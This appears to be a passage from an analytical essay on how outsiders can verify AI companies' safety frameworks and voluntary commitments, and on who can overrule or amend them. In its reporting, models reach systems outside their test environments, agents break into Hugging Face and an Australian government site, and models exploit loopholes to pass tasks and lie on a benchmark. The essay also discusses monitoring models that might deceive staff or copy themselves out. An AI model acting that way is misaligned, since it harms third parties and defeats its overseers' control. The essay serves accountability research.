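# Can outsiders verify AI companies' safety commitments, and who can overrule the safety team?

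## What have AI companies promised, and what would it mean to verify it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do when it finds them. These frameworks cover severe dangers, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks.

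METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated). Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Much of what these plans describe happens out of public view. Company staff run the tests, guard the model and decide when to release it. This raises the questions of whether outsiders can tell if a company followed its plan, and who inside the company makes the final decision when the plan conflicts with a launch date.

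### How a conditional promise works

Most frameworks consist largely of conditional promises. If a model shows capability X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before release.

In Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches this threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help has to go beyond what that person could get from the tools available in 2021. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a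 release. This matters because a company can use a model for its own coding and research before, or without, releasing it publicly.

To keep such a promise, somebody has to run the test, read the result honestly, build the safeguard and judge it good enough. A named person or body then gives the sign-off, a formal decision that the company may train the model further, use it internally or release it. An override occurs when executives go ahead against the safety staff's recommendation or without the review that the framework requires. The public sees little of this directly and relies mainly on the system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that the developer itself writes and publishes with the model.

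### The White House commitments of 2023

Frameworks are one kind of voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law required the company to make. Companies have also made joint promises at events hosted by governments, and three rounds of these matter most.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

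The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) sets out eight promises in full. The companies would do internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report with every significant new model. The last two promises, to research societal risks and to use AI against problems like cancer and climate change, are so general that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them.

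The promises were narrower than the headlines suggested. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they did not cover any model from a company slightly behind the leader. In September, the White House changed the comparison for new signatories to each company's own most advanced model.

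Beyond publishing reports on their models, the companies promised little that would let outsiders check their commitments. Wang and colleagues call it a design flaw that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether companies carried out the commitments, or to tell the public. The companies intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House's September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described them as a "bridge to government action".

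### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. This round included signatories from several countries outside the United States. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists sixteen organisations. They include most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later.

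The central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each company would name thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it would stay below them. The signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. This commitment is much stronger than anything in the 2023 text.

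The commitments also leave the companies to judge their own safety, and provide for no monitor. The companies would continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", which they would also set themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". Each signatory agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models and its framework, so a company could keep that promise by saying that they take no part. The signatories accepted a general duty of public transparency, except for information that would increase risk or that is commercially sensitive to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

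### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the executives were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had joined the two earlier rounds, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have now joined all three.

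The Accord fits on a page. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
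3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

In the Accord, the companies promised for the first time in the three rounds to have someone from outside examine their controls. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. It sets no standard for what an auditor must test, names no auditors and does not define who counts as independent. It also does not require anyone to publish an audit, and it does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, pay it and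 keep the findings private.

The Accord also differs from Seoul in that none of the four layers contains a risk threshold or a promise to hold back a model. It is mostly about checking controls, and each company decides how strict those controls are.

Some deadlines came later, when administration officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the White House's account of what they agreed. The companies would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord. These deadlines give outsiders something to look for, but only the company's own directors would review whether it had complied.

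### Existence, adherence and adequacy

Verifying a safety commitment can mean checking whether the company published the document it promised (existence), whether it did what its framework or commitment says (adherence), or whether doing what the framework says would keep the risk acceptably low (adequacy). The Seoul text lists adherence and adequacy as separate matters for outsiders to assess, but people who argue about whether a company "kept its word" often switch between the two.

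The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and it is easy to check whether they have. METR tracks them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the December 2025 version, twelve companies had published a framework and six signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. An earlier version also listed Nvidia as missing, so METR does update the list when companies publish late. IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether those count depends on the exact wording of the promise, which is public.

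Outsiders cannot hold a company to terms they have never seen, and the terms are not always public. In August 2026 the White House met with the large AI companies to settle how the government would handle frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration was not making the resulting rules public.

Adherence is much harder to verify, as the 2023 promise on model weights shows. The companies said they would limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. To check this, an outsider would need something like access logs, staff lists and the details of the detection programme. No company is likely to publish those, and it would have a reasonable justification, since the information could help someone steal the weights.

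Wang and colleagues still tried to verify the promise to secure model weights, using what sixteen companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They broke the promise into parts and gave a company credit for a part only if its own public documents showed that it had done it. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, and they say that a company may have complied without showing it. Of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also largely do not develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. The 17% therefore measures disclosure, and outsiders could not tell how secure the weights were.

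Sometimes the press reveals that a commitment is unmet. At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. The companies and the institute were in a position to know this, but the public had to wait for a journalist to report it. The responsible British ministry said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

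A more systematic way to look inside a company is a compliance review, in which an independent party assesses whether the company follows its own framework. An embedded evaluator goes further and works inside the company, with access to internal systems and staff. Either may produce a public report, but the company can ask for information to be redacted before publication, and readers then have to trust the assessor about whatever is missing. Adherence is also no longer always voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Illinois now requires safety audits, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

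Even complete access would not settle whether a commitment is adequate. Suppose a reviewer confirms that OpenAI's staff ran every test and switched on every safeguard promised for models that reach the High threshold. The reviewer would still have to judge whether "meaningful help to a novice" is the right place to draw the line or whether serious danger begins earlier. It could also be unclear whether the tests brought out everything the model can do. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey include an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model. OpenAI's framework also gives no number for how much remaining risk counts as "sufficiently" minimised, and reasonable experts could look at the same evidence and disagree.

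Loose wording also makes it harder to judge whether companies keep their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would decide, assess whether its planned response was adequate, or determine whether it had kept its word. If a company promises to reduce a risk "sufficiently" and also decides what is sufficient, an outsider will struggle to say what evidence would show that the company had broken its promise.

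A company can also follow a weak framework perfectly, or break a strict one and still take less risk than a competitor that promised almost nothing. Checking only whether companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less, and assessing only the published framework doesn't show whether they follow it.

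## How much can be checked from published documents alone?

The 17% average for securing model weights comes from a study by Wang and colleagues, who scored sixteen companies on all eight of the 2023 White House commitments, using only what the companies had published about themselves. They also released the reasons for every score, so their study is useful for judging how much an outsider can check by reading.

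### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, all worded from the original text. For example, the commitment to research societal risks became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. Each indicator was worth one point. The researchers made 480 scoring decisions across 16 companies, using evidence available up to the end of 2024.

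The researchers read system cards, research papers, blog posts, policies and bug-bounty pages. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, a standard question about each company and indicator to catch documents they had missed. They left out leaks, press reports and other people's analysis so that every company controlled its own score. Two of the researchers separately scored each pairing of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480, about three in four, and the whole team discussed the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions. The researchers attributed much of it to the wording of the commitments, since it is hard to say, for example, what would show that a company had failed to "advance privacy".

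The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%. The study also lists Adobe at 37%, but its group averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

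The six highest-scoring companies were also the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. Members averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. Members may take more care, and the Forum has published guidance on carrying out commitments like these. But they are also large companies that publish many documents, which also raises their scores under this method.

The averages for single commitments need even more careful reading. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92% and fourteen full scores. Many of those fourteen companies got full scores because they don't make audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The average among the eight companies that do make such models was 84%.

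The weight-security commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two, and no company satisfied all three. (The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible, because eleven companies had zero, and even if the other five had each satisfied two indicators, the average would be under 21%.) Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making their weights easier to steal.

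A brief mention in a published document may be enough to raise such a score. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for an insider-threat programme. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions, in a short paragraph on security, that the company has "Insider-Risk programs". Had OpenAI published that phrase before the cut-off, it might well have earned the point, though readers would still not have known whether the programme would catch anyone.

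How much a score of zero shows depends on the promise. Eight companies scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, where the average was 34%. Nobody can claim a bounty they haven't heard of, so a company has no reason to hide one, and its silence is decent evidence that none existed. Silence about insider threats is very little evidence either way. For public reporting, the promise was to publish. OpenAI scored zero for reporting its flagship model's limitations and zero for reporting the uses it was suited to. If the researchers applied their criteria fairly, those two zeros come close to a finding that OpenAI broke part of its commitment.

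The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that undermined them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Those agreements permit testing but don't show what the companies handed over.

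### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader scorecard of whether companies are doing enough, whatever they promised. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public documents and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and sent the companies a questionnaire about matters that are usually private, such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing, and internal deployment (a company's own use of its models).

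The experts gave each company a letter grade in each area and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A+ is 4.3 and an F is 0. The last column below gives the White House scores for the companies in both exercises.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score | Answered the questionnaire | White House score, end of 2024 |
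|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | 67% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | – |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | – |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | – |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | – |

The two exercises rank the companies in broadly the same order but reach very different conclusions about how well they are doing. Meta, for example, collected two thirds of the available points on the White House commitments but got a D+ from the institute. These results are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave a point for evidence that a company had done something, while the institute's experts judged whether it had done it well enough and had eighteen months of newer evidence.

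The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. Answering also helps directly, because one of the 37 indicators is whether the company took part in the institute's survey, and a company that explains its private arrangements gives the experts something to credit. xAI, for instance, didn't reply, and the experts found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. A reader can't tell from this how much safety work xAI does.

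Mistral objected to its last place, telling AFP in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that the report's framework isn't suited to its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit, because a company that releases its models this way can't monitor users or cut them off as its closed competitors can. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no full safety framework in the institute's assessment, since a developer of open models could write one as easily as any other company. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the questionnaire without getting a response.

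The index also reflects a point of view. Companies can earn credit for endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, though a company might decline to sign it and still run its tests honestly. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't retrace why a company got a C rather than a B-. I trust the index more to show which companies disclose little than to distinguish a score of 2.28 from one of 2.01.

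Outsiders can also test the models themselves instead of relying on company documents. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a tracker in December 2026 that runs 17 benchmarks on released models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a potential conflict of interest when an OpenAI model ranks first. Results like these can contradict a company's claims about how its model behaves, but they can't show whether the company ran the promised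 pre-release tests or who approved the launch.

### When the promise is to publish something

Outsiders can most reliably check a company's commitment when it is a promise to publish a document. Google had promised at the White House to publish a report on every significant new model. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, its name for a system card, and anyone could see that there was no report. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card once the model was generally available. The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

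On any ordinary reading of the 2023 text, the safety report should come with the release, so publishing it later was a breach. A report is most useful to people before they start using a model, when they are deciding whether to rely on it. The text has no exception for experimental releases, and members of the public were already using this model. Google could still say that it kept its word, because the text sets no deadline.

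xAI missed a clearer deadline, the one that the Seoul signatories had accepted for their safety frameworks. The summit in France took place in February 2025, and xAI published a draft that month which consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A more complete version followed in August, six months late by Gallagher's count. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter ones, and reports no explanation from xAI for the delay.

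The August framework then gave outsiders a rarer chance to check a safety threshold against a published number. In it, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that a coding model acting on its own may be more dangerous than a chatbot if it lies. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, just inside the limit.

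xAI had published both the limit and the result, so outsiders could compare them without access to the company. The company could still dispute which models the limit covered. OpenAI's framework has few numerical limits, so outsiders had to rely on its wording in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The system card is more cautious, stating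 that OpenAI had no definitive evidence on whether the model met the High threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, but OpenAI considers that necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards, violating its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

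The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each row lists a capability, the harm it could lead to, and the associated safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misuse before external deployment, and protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment safeguards guard against the model itself, in case it deceives the staff who use it, sabotages their research or copies itself out of the company. Large-scale internal deployment is the only condition the column gives for requiring them.

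The column describing the harm adds a qualification. OpenAI writes there that, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to get around its sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to deal with every other risk. By long-range autonomy, OpenAI means that a model can carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a human directing it.

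OpenAI interprets its commitment as requiring misalignment safeguards only if a model is High in cyber capability and also has long-range autonomy, which it believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks. The company explained this in a note in the system card on the day of the launch. It conceded that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High model needs the safeguards, and it promised to clarify the wording later.

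The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally. OpenAI treated the model as High, the High row requires misalignment safeguards, and OpenAI didn't appear to have them. The group argues that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

The rest of the framework offers some support for each side. OpenAI can point out that the only misalignment danger described in that row comes with long-range autonomy, so without autonomy the safeguard would have nothing to guard against. OpenAI also calls the entries in that column "guidelines". The Midas Project can point out that OpenAI included other conditions in the column, such as "for external deployment", but none about autonomy.

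A later passage seems to me to favour the watchdog. It lists arguments OpenAI may use to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI would make that argument in a Safeguards Report, an internal document setting out the risks and the evidence that the safeguards work. If a lack of autonomy is something OpenAI would show in the report, it is odd for it also to exempt the company from the requirement.

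OpenAI makes another relevant commitment in a separate table on capabilities it is still learning to measure. In the entry for long-range autonomy, OpenAI commits to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model is High in any category it tracks. Taken literally, that covers every High model, including earlier ones that OpenAI had treated as High in biology. But the line could also describe what OpenAI will do once it finds that a High model has long-range autonomy, and that reading supports the company. I don't see how an outsider could tell from the document which reading is right.

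If OpenAI's reading is right, it matters a great deal whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI says in the system card that it has no robust way to test for this. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework. The Midas Project replies that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company can't be sure.

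The system card also reports that experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, saw it still making progress on difficult cyber problems after tens of hours of analysis. This is evidence that the model can keep working productively for long periods, and it is a reason to be less confident in OpenAI's conclusion. It doesn't prove long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, because finding software flaws for government experts is different from planning and carrying out an attack without direction.

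OpenAI handled uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cyber capability, so it treated the model as High. Its tests for autonomy were weaker, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. The two capabilities also overlap, since one way for a model to qualify as High in cyber capability is to automate a cyberattack from end to end. If OpenAI can't rule that out, it will have trouble explaining why it can rule out long-range autonomy.

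The two sides are much closer on what protection was in place. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed the activity afterwards. In the system card, it accepts that this doesn't prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It also thinks the monitoring gives some sign that the model has a low propensity for misalignment. So if the framework required the full safeguards for that internal use, OpenAI has come close to admitting that it didn't have them.

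Several people outside the company found the wording clear enough. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same view. I think they have the stronger case on the wording alone. But OpenAI, which wrote it, says it meant something else, and no independent body was responsible for deciding between the two readings before the model was released. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

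More disclosure of the kind OpenAI has promised wouldn't settle the dispute either, because OpenAI never promised to publish the evidence most likely to decide it. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish its evaluations for each "Tracked Category", such as biology or cybersecurity. Long-range autonomy is only a "Research Category", for which the company offers summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group's reasoning goes into an internal record. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but the public has no such right.

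### What stays inside the company

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is unusual because a document about a public launch happened to contain information about internal use. The system card showed that OpenAI had begun this monitoring only five months earlier. The framework applies to some systems that OpenAI uses only internally, but the company commits to publishing results for "major deployments" and doesn't say whether an internal one counts. System cards normally come out with a release. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. For the test, it switched off the classifiers that its public products use to block dangerous cyber activity. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of every published system card would have known how OpenAI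 protected the version it sold, but very little about the conditions of that test.

Security is almost as hard to check. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, restrictions on outgoing data, and monitoring, but gives no test results for them. The paragraph refers to the weights that power "ChatGPT agent", a product from July 2025, which suggests that OpenAI copied it from an older card. The protections may well be excellent, but an outsider can't tell whether anyone reviewed them again for the new model.

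A company can also run safety tests without publishing the results. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and this update appears to meet that condition. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had run further evaluations and that they showed the model was safe to release.

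Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google gave it a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model, which would mean that the public used the new model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Google's account may be accurate. If so, Google followed its framework, but its users still have only a spokesperson's word for the results.

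Incidents can take months to come out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government site, and OpenAI reported it to the Australian government in September. July's AI Safety Index had an evidence cut-off of 3 June, but even with an August cut-off it could not have included the incident unless someone inside the company or someone watching the site had disclosed it.

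## Can a company change its commitments when they begin to bind?

Companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, which limits what an outsider could verify even with access to every log and test result. Suppose a company has promised to have a safeguard in place before releasing a model, and realises a month before the launch that the safeguard won't be ready. It can delay the launch, break the promise or amend the framework. If it drops the requirement the day before release, a reviewer who checks whether the company followed its framework will find no violation. A company could do this every year, complying with each version of its framework without ever holding back a model because of it.

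Something like this happened on a small scale at Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first of the frameworks. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy during its first year. For example, the policy called for a round of tests every three months, and Anthropic had finished one round three days late. The new version of the policy, published at the same time, set the interval at six months. Anthropic had also failed to design some tests to show the required safety margin between a model and the next danger threshold, and the new version dropped that margin.

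Anthropic responded to both breaches by loosening the rule. It had sensible reasons, since the three-month cycle pushed its teams towards frequent tests instead of better ones, and its techniques couldn't yet measure the margin with confidence. It also voluntarily disclosed the lapses, which outsiders probably wouldn't have found.

### Who can change the rules, and how quickly

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the company's directors, so the board must consult the Trust but doesn't need its consent. Anthropic must record the changes in a changelog and publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so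 the public may get no advance notice. Its promise to keep the policy on its website covers only the current version, but it has kept the earlier versions there too, several of them with a marked-up copy showing each change.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework sets no period of public notice. Two months before Version 2 came out, OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) mentioned that the company was working on "refinements to our risk thresholds", but outsiders couldn't comment usefully on the refinements without seeing the wording.

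California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. The law therefore requires companies to give reasons, but not advance notice. It may also miss the most important documents, because Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate framework for legal purposes. Anthropic published its version just before the law took effect, and Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, three months after the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. It covers released models and, only "in some cases", those OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, but may now be able to amend it without triggering the law's disclosure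 requirement.

### Three amendments

Two amendments by Anthropic and one by OpenAI loosened promises that the companies were about to face, or might soon have faced.

| Amendment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, 14 May 2025 | Excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | Only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards can be deployed | "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" |
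| Anthropic's RSP 3.0, 24 February 2026 | "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", of its safety recommendations for the industry (wording from Version 3.4) |

The ASL-3 Security Standard is a set of protections against the theft of model weights. Anthropic required it for models including those that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied the standard when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after amending the standard.

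The amendment, which Anthropic called "a minor revision", changed only a footnote, but it added exclusions for many of the people a security team would worry about. The old footnote explicitly excluded only employees who were both highly skilled and compromised by a state. The new one also excludes skilled employees acting alone and any employee compromised by a state, regardless of skill.

Anthropic says in its changelog that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considers a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, a more likely cause of this than theft, and says few employees could steal the weights. The comparison is plausible, but a single employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic could not recall it, whereas it can often patch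 a jailbreak. Anthropic also doesn't say in the changelog whether its security in May 2025 would have met the old wording, so an outsider can't tell whether it changed the wording because it had thought harder about the threat or because it was running out of time.

OpenAI's amendment allows it to lower its safety requirements when a competitor is less careful. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the limit on deployment didn't depend on what anyone else did. OpenAI announced the new clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a news report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), quotes it in full. Before lowering a requirement, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards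 stronger than the competitor's.

The public acknowledgement is a real protection, because OpenAI could not use the clause in secret without breaking its word. The other conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival has already given everyone an unguarded model that can help make a biological weapon, a second such model adds little to the overall risk. So the more reckless the rival, the more easily OpenAI can meet the condition on overall risk. Keeping stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none is also a low standard.

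The same update removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the old "Critical" level described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. He may be right, but OpenAI did at least publish its reason, so outsiders could dispute it.

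### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

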